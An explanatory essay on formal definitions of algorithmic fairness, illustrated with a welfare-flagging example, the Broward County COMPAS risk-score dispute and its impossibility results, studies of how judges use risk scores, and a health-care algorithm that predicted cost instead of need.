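# Choosing a formal definition of fairness for a particular use, and detecting the unintended effects

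## How a principle becomes a formula

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decision systems treat people, especially whether they disadvantage a protected group. A protected group is one defined by a trait, such as race, sex or nationality, on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. Banks use automated systems to judge loan applications, employers to sort CVs, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial. An organisation that promises fair decisions eventually has to translate "fair" into a formal definition, which is a condition on the system's inputs, outputs or errors that someone can verify by calculation. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports noted in *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* that academics have listed dozens of these definitions, some of which are incompatible with one another.

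Amsterdam built a model, Smart Check, trained on old case files to flag welfare applications that deserve a closer look. An investigation is unpleasant for applicants, who may have to provide bank statements, attend a meeting or accept a home visit. According to the model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, groups will get "more equal" treatment on almost all sensitive characteristics than under the existing process. A programmer cannot yet write a test for that, because equal treatment can be read in several ways, and each gives a different number. It might mean the same share of investigations in each group, or the same risk of a pointless investigation. That risk could be calculated for everyone who applies, for everyone who filled in the form correctly, or for everyone the model flags.

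### Five rates from one table

Suppose 1,000 people from Group A and 1,000 from Group B apply, and the city later finds out which applications contained an error.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Error, flagged (true positive, TP) | 120 | 300 |
| No error, flagged (false positive, FP) | 120 | 200 |
| Error, not flagged (false negative, FN) | 80 | 100 |
| No error, not flagged (true negative, TN) | 680 | 400 |

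The base rate, the share of a group that actually has the outcome the model predicts, is 20% in Group A and 40% in Group B. Five common measures can be calculated from the same eight counts.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone | 24% | 50% |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 15% | 33% |
| False negative rate | FN ÷ (FN + TP) | 40% | 25% |
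| False discovery rate | FP ÷ (FP + TP) | 50% | 40% |
| False positive share | FP ÷ everyone | 12% | 20% |

Each measure yields a definition of fairness once someone requires it to be equal across groups, and each expresses a different person's complaint.

Equal selection rates, also known as demographic or statistical parity, address the complaint "you investigate people like me more often". This definition ignores whether the applications contained errors. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), a catalogue of definitions, gives reasons for wanting it despite this. Being selected may be unwelcome whether or not an application contains errors, and the records of which applications did may be unreliable. If past investigators looked harder at Group B, their extra scrutiny accounts for some of the gap between 20% and 40%.

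The false positive rate reflects the concern of an honest applicant, who might ask, "I made no mistake, so would you have left me alone had I belonged to the other group?" In the table, an honest member of Group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged as an honest member of Group A. The false discovery rate is calculated among the people the model has flagged, and on this measure Group A has the grievance. Half of the flags in Group A lead to nothing, against 40% in Group B, so a member of Group A can object that the city investigates them on weaker grounds. Mitchell and colleagues associate this measure with the decision-maker, who knows when deciding that a person has been flagged but not whether the flag is correct.

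Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures that show the same split in real data. Among applicants with nothing wrong, the city's original model was more likely to flag those who were not Dutch, but its flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken.

It is less obvious who would complain about the false negative rate. People whose mistakes the city overlooked are unlikely to object, so the objection comes from people whose mistakes it caught, or from taxpayers. But in a system that finds families in need of food assistance, a false negative is a family that goes without, so the same formula now measures errors that harm the people the system misses. *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, therefore suggests looking first at false positives where the intervention punishes people and at false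 negatives where it helps them. Who is harmed, and so which error to look at first, depends on the deployment context: the decision a system serves, the people it affects, what each kind of error does to them, and the institution that acts on the output.

The false positive share is the chance that any member of a group, honest or not, faces a pointless investigation. It differs from the false positive rate only in its denominator, which is the whole group rather than just its innocent members, but this can matter enormously. Rodolfa and colleagues construct an extreme case. A court jails 100 of the 1,000 people in one group, 10 of them wrongly, and the other 900 are all guilty but free. In another group it jails 300 of 3,000, 30 of them wrongly, and the remaining 2,700 are all innocent. Both groups have a false positive share of 1% and a false discovery rate of 10%. Yet all ten innocent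 people in the first group are in jail, a false positive rate of 100%, against 1.1% in the second. The false positive share still has a practical advantage where records of who is innocent are poor, because it can be calculated without counting the innocent.

The city cannot equalise every measure, because some pairs cannot both be equal when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. Suppose it improves the model so that only 120 members of Group B are mistakenly flagged, with the other errors unchanged. The false positive share is now 12% in both groups. But the false discovery rate falls to 29% in Group B and stays at 50% in Group A, so the gap on that measure grows from 10 points to 21. Nobody in Group A is worse off, but their complaint is stronger, and the city has to decide whose complaint takes priority. Lighthouse Reports observed that governments often prefer measures of how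 reliable the predictions are, while civil rights groups often prefer measures of who bears the burden of investigations.

Many models produce a score first, and the agency flags everyone above some threshold. Calibration is a condition on the score. Among people with the same score, the outcome must occur at the same rate in every group. If 60 of every 100 Group A applicants with a score of 0.6 turn out to have made an error, the same should hold in Group B. Investigators have good reason to want this, because otherwise the same score would mean different things for different groups. Calibration is also fairly easy to achieve. Mitchell and colleagues report that a flexible model with enough good data can come close to it with no special effort, sometimes even without the group label, because the other columns predict group membership well. A calibrated score is therefore weak evidence that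 anyone worked on fairness.

### Definitions that do not compare group rates

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes three situations in which groups are selected at equal rates but individuals are still plainly treated unfairly. A firm that wants to keep a minority out might deliberately select unqualified people from that minority, so that it can use their failure to justify rejecting the group later. An advertiser might show a product to two groups at equal rates, but choose interested people in one and uninterested people in the other. A recruiter might look for talent among economics graduates, unaware that in one community the most gifted students go into engineering. The recruiter means no harm, but goes wrong by ignoring which group the candidates come from.

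The most familiar proposal is to ignore the group by keeping the protected trait out of the model, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. Anyone can check it by looking at the list of inputs. It fails because other inputs act as proxies, meaning that they stand in for the protected trait. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) gives the example of a school whose admission model selects hardly any foreign applicants. The administrator removes nationality from the data, but the results stay the same because postcode is closely related to nationality.

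Removing the trait can even create unfairness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car insurer that cannot observe aggressive driving but can observe the colour of the car. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, for reasons unrelated to their driving, and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that prices on colour alone overcharges people of that race. If the model also receives race as an input, it can separate the part of the preference for red that comes from race from the part that comes from aggression, and in a simple linear model the overcharge disappears. Anyone who relies on unawareness must therefore still judge what each remaining input indicates, and for which people.

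Dwork and colleagues proposed a different principle, that a system should treat similar people similarly. Their condition, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition, is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d(x, y) measures how different people x and y are with respect to the task, M(x) lists the system's probability of giving person x each possible outcome, and D measures how far apart two such lists are. With only two outcomes and the simplest choice of D, D is the difference between two people's chances of a given outcome, so two applicants at a distance of 0.05 may differ in their chance of an investigation by at most five percentage points. Giving everyone the same chance would satisfy the condition trivially, so the method also specifies a loss to the agency for each outcome and searches for the rule with the lowest loss that meets the condition.

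The condition then depends on the similarity measure d, which the mathematics does not supply. Someone has to decide, for example, whether two applicants who declared the same income are still similar if one of them filled in the form in a second language. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) raises this question of what similarity means, and points to a proposal by the computer scientist Christina Ilvento to bring in a human arbiter. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organisation to propose it. They wanted it to be public and open to continual revision, and conceded that justifying access to such a measure was among the hardest parts of their framework. They also proved that their condition guarantees roughly equal selection rates for two groups only if the measure already places those groups close together.

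The choice of fairness measure depends on a belief about the data. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities on which one would like to base a decision, such as a student's potential, from the records available, such as exam results. One can assume either that the records reflect the qualities fairly well, or that the groups are alike in these qualities and any difference in their records comes from how society produced those records. The qualities are unobservable, so one cannot tell from the records alone which assumption is right. In their analysis, guaranteeing that similar people get similar decisions requires the first assumption, while guaranteeing non-discrimination between groups requires the second.

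Kusner and colleagues compare a person with the same person in a world where the trait had been different. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same in that world. In symbols, with A for the trait, X for the person's other recorded features and Ŷ for the prediction,

P(Ŷ = y, had A been a | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ = y, had A been a′ | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the trait. This is more than changing one entry in a spreadsheet. A different race might have meant a different school, neighbourhood and income, and the calculation has to carry those changes through. It needs a causal model, a diagram of what influences what with an equation for each quantity. The analyst first uses the person's record to infer the background factors that nobody recorded, then changes the trait in the equations, and finally works out what the prediction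 would have been. A predictor that uses only things the trait does not influence passes automatically. The trouble is that for race or sex there may be few such things on file.

For example, Kusner and colleagues used survey data on 21,790 students at American law schools to predict first-year grades from entrance-exam scores and earlier grades. They believed that race and sex had influenced all of these scores and grades. So they assumed that each student had an unrecorded level of "knowledge", independent of race and sex, which they inferred and used as the only basis for prediction. This made the predictions modestly less accurate, with a root-mean-square error of 0.929, against 0.873 for a model with every feature and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. When they changed students' race within their causal model, the predictions of both comparison models changed, even though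 one of them did not use race as an input.

But nobody has measured "knowledge", and the test depended on assuming that the diagram containing it was correct. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, so assumptions of this kind are in general impossible to refute, even with experimental data on every variable. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) traces the difficulty to an earlier step, the choice of which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to ours. Scholars also disagree about whether "had this applicant been white" describes anything definite, or whether only narrower conditions do, such as a different name on the CV. Even with an agreed diagram, if race affects education and education affects hiring, someone has to make a moral judgement about whether that route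 from race to the job is acceptable.

### The charge that fairness becomes a technical problem

Every definition so far rests on a judgement that the formula does not contain, and people may forget that judgement once they have the formula. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the standard routine, in which a practitioner selects a metric, computes one number on a test set and compares it with a fixed threshold. For small groups, that number may be mostly noise. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues) objects that work on bias is often reduced to enforcing an arbitrarily chosen metric. The City of Amsterdam warned its developers against the common misconception that fairness in models is a purely technical problem.

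Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, turned this worry into a systematic critique. Fairness, they argue, is a property of institutions such as courts and labour markets, and it is a category error to ascribe it to a piece of software. They name five traps for designers:

- The framing trap is to draw the system's boundary too narrowly. A vendor guarantees a limit on racial disparity in bail scores, but judges follow the scores only some of the time, and the guarantee lapses.
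- The portability trap is to move a solution from one context to another. A risk tool that suits one court district goes to a second one, where people have different concerns about fairness.
- The formalism trap is to take the formula for the whole concept. In American employment law, a test that a group passes at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group prompts further questions, about business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives, and software that enforces the 80% figure leaves those out.
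- The ripple effect trap is to ignore how a system changes its surroundings. Judges who see a score for dangerousness at every sentencing may come to give it more weight than rehabilitation, which has no score.
- The solutionism trap is to assume that technology is the answer. A court buys software to predict who will miss a hearing without asking whether people miss hearings because they are poor.

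Mitchell and colleagues list alternatives the court in the last example might have tried, such as text-message reminders, help with transport and payment for childcare. No condition on the model's error rates would have revealed these options, because the error rates describe only the choice between release and detention.

Selbst and colleagues argue from illustrations and the history of older technologies, which shows that these failures can happen but not how common they are. Still, their point about conflicting definitions seems hard to dispute. Mathematics can show that two definitions conflict, but the choice between them must depend on the social context. For example, a false positive in a bail hearing can keep someone in jail, while in CV screening it leads to an unnecessary interview for the employer.

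Defenders of formal definitions accept much of this but reply that having none is worse. A caseworker who picks files by instinct also has a false positive rate for each group, but nobody has calculated it. Rodolfa and colleagues point out that one can compute the same measures for any set of decisions and outcomes, whether a model, a judge or a rule of thumb produced the decisions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that quantitative work can force people to state assumptions and goals they would otherwise ignore, and Friedler and colleagues wanted to make the values embedded in a system visible so that people could choose them. In the invented example, a city that equalises the false positive share has put Group B's complaint ahead of Group A's, and a councillor or benefit claimant can object to that choice once it is written down.

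The reply is a good one, but it depends on publication, because outsiders can't examine a formula that never leaves the technical team. They need the definition, the reasons for it and preferably the underlying counts, which would let them calculate the measures the city did not choose. They also need a way to get the definition changed. Selbst and colleagues warn that "Code calcifies", meaning that the public understanding of fairness keeps shifting after the programmers have fixed theirs.

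Any actual case therefore raises three separate questions: what the organisation defined, who chose the definition and whether the people who bear the errors had a say, and what anyone checked afterwards. The definition includes the formula, the groups it compares and the target variable, which is the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. In the welfare example, the target is a past investigator's opinion that a file deserved attention, so even a "true" positive is true only according to that opinion. Later checks matter because, as Rodolfa and colleagues stress, fairness in a model's predictions is only a stand-in for fairness in what happens to people once the model is in use. A city can choose a sensible formula with its residents' agreement and still find that the balance it achieved on old files does not hold for new applications.

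## Risk scores in criminal courts: two fairness tests that cannot both be met

After an arrest in the United States, a judge must often decide whether the defendant may go home until trial. Many courts give the judge a risk score, a numerical estimate of how likely the defendant is to offend again. One of the best-known scoring tools is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which Northpointe, now called equivant, sells to courts and prison services. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS's core scores derive from 137 questions and that the company keeps the calculations secret. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant disputed that all 137 feed the risk score, saying that most record a defendant's needs.

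In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answered the questionnaire. The software gave each person three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of reoffending, of violent reoffending and of missing a court date. It labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whether to release people before trial.

### The dispute over Broward County

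In 2016 ProPublica published an analysis of these scores. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters obtained 2013 and 2014 scores for 18,610 people and kept the 11,757 people scored before trial. They matched names and dates of birth with court and jail records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They had two full years of records for 7,214 people. They counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

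| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, higher risk (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Not rearrested, higher risk (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low risk (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Not rearrested, low risk (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |

Among defendants whom the police did not rearrest, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants higher risk. Among those they did rearrest, it had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants low risk. So its mistakes tended to count against Black defendants and in favour of white ones. Even when ProPublica adjusted for earlier crimes, later rearrest, age and sex, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

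Northpointe replied that ProPublica had picked the wrong test. Northpointe's scores were roughly calibrated, so a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. The table supports this fairly well. The police rearrested 63% of the Black defendants labelled higher risk and 59% of the white defendants given the same label. The computer scientist Manish Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, observes that the argument was about the right way to measure racial bias. Neither side disputed the basic pattern in the data.

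### Why the gap had to appear

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that the two tests are mathematically linked through the positive predictive value (PPV), which is one minus the false discovery rate.

Take a group of N people, and let p be its base rate. Then Np people have the outcome. The tool misses a share FNR of them (the false negative rate) and flags the rest:

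TP = Np × (1 − FNR).

Among the people it flags, the share who have the outcome is PPV and the share who do not is 1 − PPV. So for every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The false positive rate (FPR) divides these false positives by everyone without the outcome, which is N(1 − p) people. Substituting the first two lines, N cancels and leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

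Nothing in this depends on how the tool works. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here are the Broward figures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate p | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |

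If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and false negative rate for Black defendants as for white ones, only p/(1 − p) would have differed, and the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been 38%. Unequal base rates are therefore enough to produce about 15 points of the 21-point gap. Most of the remainder arises because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were later rearrested than of the white defendants who were. At a given predictive value, a tool that flags more of a group's reoffenders also flags more of its members who do not reoffend.

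ProPublica's data contain an error that affects this calculation. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had failed to apply their two-year cut-off to people who reoffended, so the data included too many of them. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the predictive values. Because the false positive and false negative rates are each calculated only among people with the same outcome, they change little, and the disparity that ProPublica reported remains.

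Chouldechova also worked out how such a gap could affect sentences under a hypothetical rule that gives higher-risk defendants the maximum for their offence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups equals the difference in false positive rates times the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. Based on the Broward figures, with a range of 0 to 12 months, Black defendants in this category would get about two and a half extra months on average. The gap in false positive rates also appeared among people charged with misdemeanours and people with few earlier offences.

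Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). It concerns three conditions on the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. The first is calibration within each group, in the strict sense that a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of reoffending. The second is that people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that the same holds for people who will not reoffend.

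The core of the proof is short. Let x be the average score of people who will not reoffend and y the average score of people who will. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. But that average is also a mixture of x and y, so

p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, which rearranges to 1 − y = x·(1 − p)/p.

If x and y are the same in both groups while p differs, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1. This is perfect prediction, the first exception to the theorem. The second is equal base rates, which allow a tool to meet all three conditions by giving everybody the same score, although it would be useless to a judge. Raghavan stresses that the theorem applies equally to people who estimate risk, so a court cannot avoid it by discarding its software.

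### What the results leave open

Chouldechova's identity links three error measures through the base rate, so a designer can equalise any two of them, which leaves the third unequal. A tool that lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to 23.5% while keeping the predictive value at the white level would miss about 68% of the Black defendants whom the police later rearrested. A tool that equalised both error rates at the white figures would need stronger evidence before labelling a Black defendant higher risk, so that 70% of those labelled were later rearrested, compared with 59% for white defendants. Chouldechova thought giving up equal predictive value might be the best option in at least some cases.

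A designer may also accept moderate gaps on all three measures. Suppose the figures for white defendants stay the same, and a higher threshold for Black defendants moves their false negative rate to 43% and their predictive value to 66%. The identity then gives a false positive rate of 31%. The gaps between the groups would be about 5 points in false negative rate, 7 in predictive value and 8 in false positive rate, compared with about 20, 4 and 21 for COMPAS. The arithmetic allows this result, but whether COMPAS is informative enough to achieve it is an empirical question, and separate thresholds by race raise legal objections.

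Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come very close to meeting all three of their conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The smaller the permitted gaps, the fewer real tools can stay within them.

Some fairness definitions can be met together even when base rates differ. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie (2025) examined which of seven common definitions for yes-or-no predictions can be met exactly at the same time under those conditions, without forcing the tool into a trivial pattern. They found 12 combinations to which no further definition can be added, seven pairs and five triples. This is slightly more encouraging than the phrase "impossibility theorem" suggests, but each added condition restricts the errors a tool may make, and with some base rates a combination is possible only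 if the tool performs badly for one group.

### Is calibration the only requirement?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that, of the group criteria in the debate, only calibration within groups is plausibly a condition that a fair predictor must satisfy. If he is right, fairness does not require a risk score to meet both tests.

In his argument, everyone receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and goes into one of two rooms. A predictor ignores the room, reports the labeled chance as the person's score, and predicts heads whenever the score exceeds one half. Room A has twelve people with 0.75 coins and eight with 0.125 coins. Room B has ten people with 0.6 coins and ten with 0.4 coins. On average, ten people in each room will flip heads, so the base rates are equal.

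| Expected result | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False discovery rate | 25% | 40% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, but every measure in the table differs between the rooms. Room B has more errors because its coins are harder to predict. Still, people in Room B seem to have no grounds for complaint, since the predictor used the best possible information about each person's own coin and treated everybody alike. Hedden reasoned that if a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.

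The example is a good argument against the view that an error-rate gap is unfair by definition. It does not show that COMPAS was fair, and Hedden did not claim that calibration is sufficient for fairness. A predictor that did not use the labels in Room A and gave everyone there a score of 0.5 would still be calibrated, even though it discarded information that matters a great deal to the eight people with 0.125 coins.

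Most of the published replies question whether Hedden's conclusions about coins apply to people. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, in *People Are Not Coins* (2022), pointed out that Hedden's predictor uses a fact about each individual's own coin, whereas tools like COMPAS score a person based on what happened to other people with similar records. They argued that this difference matters morally, so a fairness condition that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for people. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), defended the view that a model's worse performance for a systematically disadvantaged group can itself be grounds for moral criticism, whatever anyone does with its predictions. Hedden's example does not include such a group, since nobody had disadvantaged the people in Room B. Benjamin Eva, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking*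 (2022), proposed another group criterion, which requires differences between groups' average scores to match differences in their base rates. The coin predictor satisfies this criterion, so the example gives no reason to reject it.

By contrast, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman had argued earlier, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), that equal predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness is mostly about how the judge should treat the defendant. The balance between the two kinds of error therefore seems more relevant to fairness, and Hellman took a disparity in it as a sign of possible unfairness, but not as proof. It seems sensible to read the gap in the Broward figures the same way, as a reason to examine why base rates differ, how good the evidence is for each group, and what a higher-risk label does to the person who gets it.

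### Rearrest and reoffending

Both sides of the Broward dispute used arrests to measure reoffending, but the judge wants to know about crimes, whether or not they lead to arrest. Chouldechova acknowledged this as a key limitation of her analysis. She cited FBI clearance rates of 46% for violent crimes and 19.4% for property crimes, so some people in the "not rearrested" rows probably did reoffend. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, every rate in the table may be misleading.

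The problem is at least as serious for calibration as for error rates. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of rearrest, and the police catch 60% of reoffenders in the first defendant's group and 40% in the second's, and never arrest an innocent person. The first defendant then has a 50% chance of reoffending and the second a 75% chance. Their identical scores are calibrated for rearrest but badly miscalibrated for reoffending, which disadvantages the first defendant, whose group is more heavily policed.

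Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, collected evidence that American arrest data are skewed in this way. The evidence is most direct for drugs, because people can be surveyed about their behaviour whether or not the police caught them. Black people accounted for 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of people who used illegal drugs. If the recorded outcome is biased, they argued, a fairness adjustment that makes a score less accurate at predicting rearrest need not make it less accurate at predicting crime. An adjustment that corrects for no more than the bias in arrests would therefore not reduce public safety, contrary to critics who say that fairness adjustments make predictions less accurate and so put more dangerous people on the street.

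To estimate bias in COMPAS scores, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai applied three causal methods to ProPublica's data. One reweights the data so that Black and other defendants have similar recorded features, another matches similar individuals, and the third uses many decision trees to compare similar defendants. They estimated that being Black raised a person's score by 12% to 19%. They wrote that they had controlled for criminal history, but the paper's summary of the variables includes no count of earlier arrests or convictions, so part of the estimate may reflect differences in criminal records.

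They then trained a standard statistical model on the file, and the racial disparity grew. The impact ratio, which would be 1 if both groups fared equally, fell from 0.48 in the data to 0.38 in the model's predictions. They concluded that such models amplify the bias in their training data. However, the file contains COMPAS's scores for defendants in Broward, not the data Northpointe used to build COMPAS. The result therefore shows only that a simple model trained to imitate COMPAS exaggerates its disparities.

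Finally, they adjusted models to satisfy a formal definition and checked the predictions against later rearrests. They did this once for equal selection rates and once for equal error rates, each time with an unadjusted model for comparison. Adding up their counts for all 1,244 people gives the following totals:

| Model | Not rearrested, labelled high risk | Rearrested, labelled low risk | Correct labels |
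|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted, first comparison | 90 | 231 | 74% |
| Equal selection rates | 3 | 421 | 66% |
| Unadjusted, second comparison | 141 | 151 | 77% |
| Equal error rates | 39 | 261 | 76% |

The model with equal selection rates achieved them by labelling 98% of people low risk. It was barely more accurate than labelling everyone low risk, which would have been right 65% of the time. It is hard to regard this as a correction for biased arrests, because the model also missed nearly everyone outside the Black group whom the police rearrested.

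The model with equal error rates supports the paper's thesis better, although the paper emphasises it less. It was almost as accurate as the unadjusted model. It wrongly labelled 27 Black defendants high risk instead of 96, and 12 other defendants instead of 45. But it also missed 110 more people whom the police later rearrested. Whether that is a drawback overall depends on how bad it is to detain someone needlessly, and on how many of those arrests reflect the crimes that judges worry about. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that accuracy at predicting rearrest cannot settle this. But to show that the drawback of fairness is overstated, they would need an estimate of how biased arrests are, and they had only an indication, which they did not regard as conclusive. Their estimate of the racial gap in scores was similar to the 11% gap in pretrial detention that an earlier study had found.

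### What judges did with the scores

Researchers have studied how judges respond to risk scores in three American jurisdictions. None of the studies examined COMPAS, so their findings are evidence about risk scores in general.

Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk assessment before trial. It also made release without a money bond the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could override this default. The economist Alex Albright, in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), compared bail decisions before and after the law and found that racial disparities grew. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the new default more often. The same judge was also more likely to override it for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar white defendant. In later work, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright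 compared cases in which judges received explicit recommendations with cases in which they did not. Separately from any effect of the score, a lenient recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions in borderline cases by about 40%.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) followed Kentucky over a longer period. As Cofone and Khern-am-nuai recount, rural defendants had been about 8 percentage points more likely than others to stay in jail before trial. Rural courts responded more strongly to the law, and the gap closed, then reversed. Outside rural areas, the release rate fell from about 70% in January 2010 to 55% in January 2016. Missed court dates and crime before trial both rose after the law. Equal error rates in the scores would not have prevented any of this, because the differences arose from how courts used the scores.

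Virginia introduced risk assessment at sentencing, partly to steer low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies away from prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges lengthened sentences for people with high scores and shortened them for people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges relied on the scores less over time.

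This was partly because judges were pursuing other aims. Defendants under 23 received sentences almost 30% shorter than older defendants at the same level of risk. Young people reoffend more often, so a tool that predicts reoffending gives them high risk scores, but many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy. Less defensibly, Black defendants received sentences 12% to 24% longer than white defendants with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had strictly followed the tool, defendants would have been much less likely to be imprisoned, but reoffending would have risen slightly and the young would have received relatively longer sentences.

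Both of these studies had to infer what would have happened without the scores. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided that problem by using case numbers to randomise whether the judge saw the results of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed the first cases, just under 1,900, and found that seeing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or defendants' later behaviour. There were hints that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated risky, which would widen an existing difference between the sexes. It had little effect on racial differences. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), a later analysis of the trial by members of the same team, found that the recommendations did not significantly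 improve the accuracy of cash bail decisions, and that following the tool alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made.

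## A health-care programme that predicted cost instead of need

Critics could show that rearrest was a doubtful measure of reoffending in Broward County, but not how inaccurate it was, because nobody there had a record of undetected crimes. Researchers who studied a health-care algorithm, by contrast, had both the costs it predicted and good evidence of the health needs those costs were supposed to represent.

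Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra primary care appointments, attention from dedicated nurses and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide who should have them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) cites an industry estimate that such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

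Ideally the software would estimate how much each patient would gain from joining, which means comparing the patient's future with and without the programme. That is a hard causal problem, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most. Many developers also assume that these patients will cost the most. The task is then to predict next year's medical spending, and insurers have excellent records of spending.

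### The same score, but worse health

Obermeyer and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm scored each patient every year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration by the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those of their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

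At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The difference in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was large enough to imply a 30% difference in mortality.

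To estimate how many places this gap affected, the researchers simulated a selection without it. They replaced white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This figure comes from a simulation that used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no algorithm knows in advance, and that never gave a place to a sicker white patient from below the threshold. It therefore doesn't show the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, although Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) present it that way in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict chronic conditions, the Black share of its top group was 26.7%, compared with 14.1% for a cost model trained in the same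 way. That near doubling is a better guide to what changing the target can do.

### Why a fairness check would have passed

The algorithm did not use race as an input, so it would have passed a test of unawareness. It was also close to calibrated for cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Black patients made up 12% of the sample but nearly 18% of those above the automatic threshold, so they crossed it about 1.6 times as often as white patients. An auditor who looked only at selection rates might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

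Cost understated Black patients' need because hospitals and insurers had spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. A Black patient cost $1,801 less a year than a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the reasons for the lower spending include transport, work, childcare, doctors' attitudes and patients' distrust of the health system.

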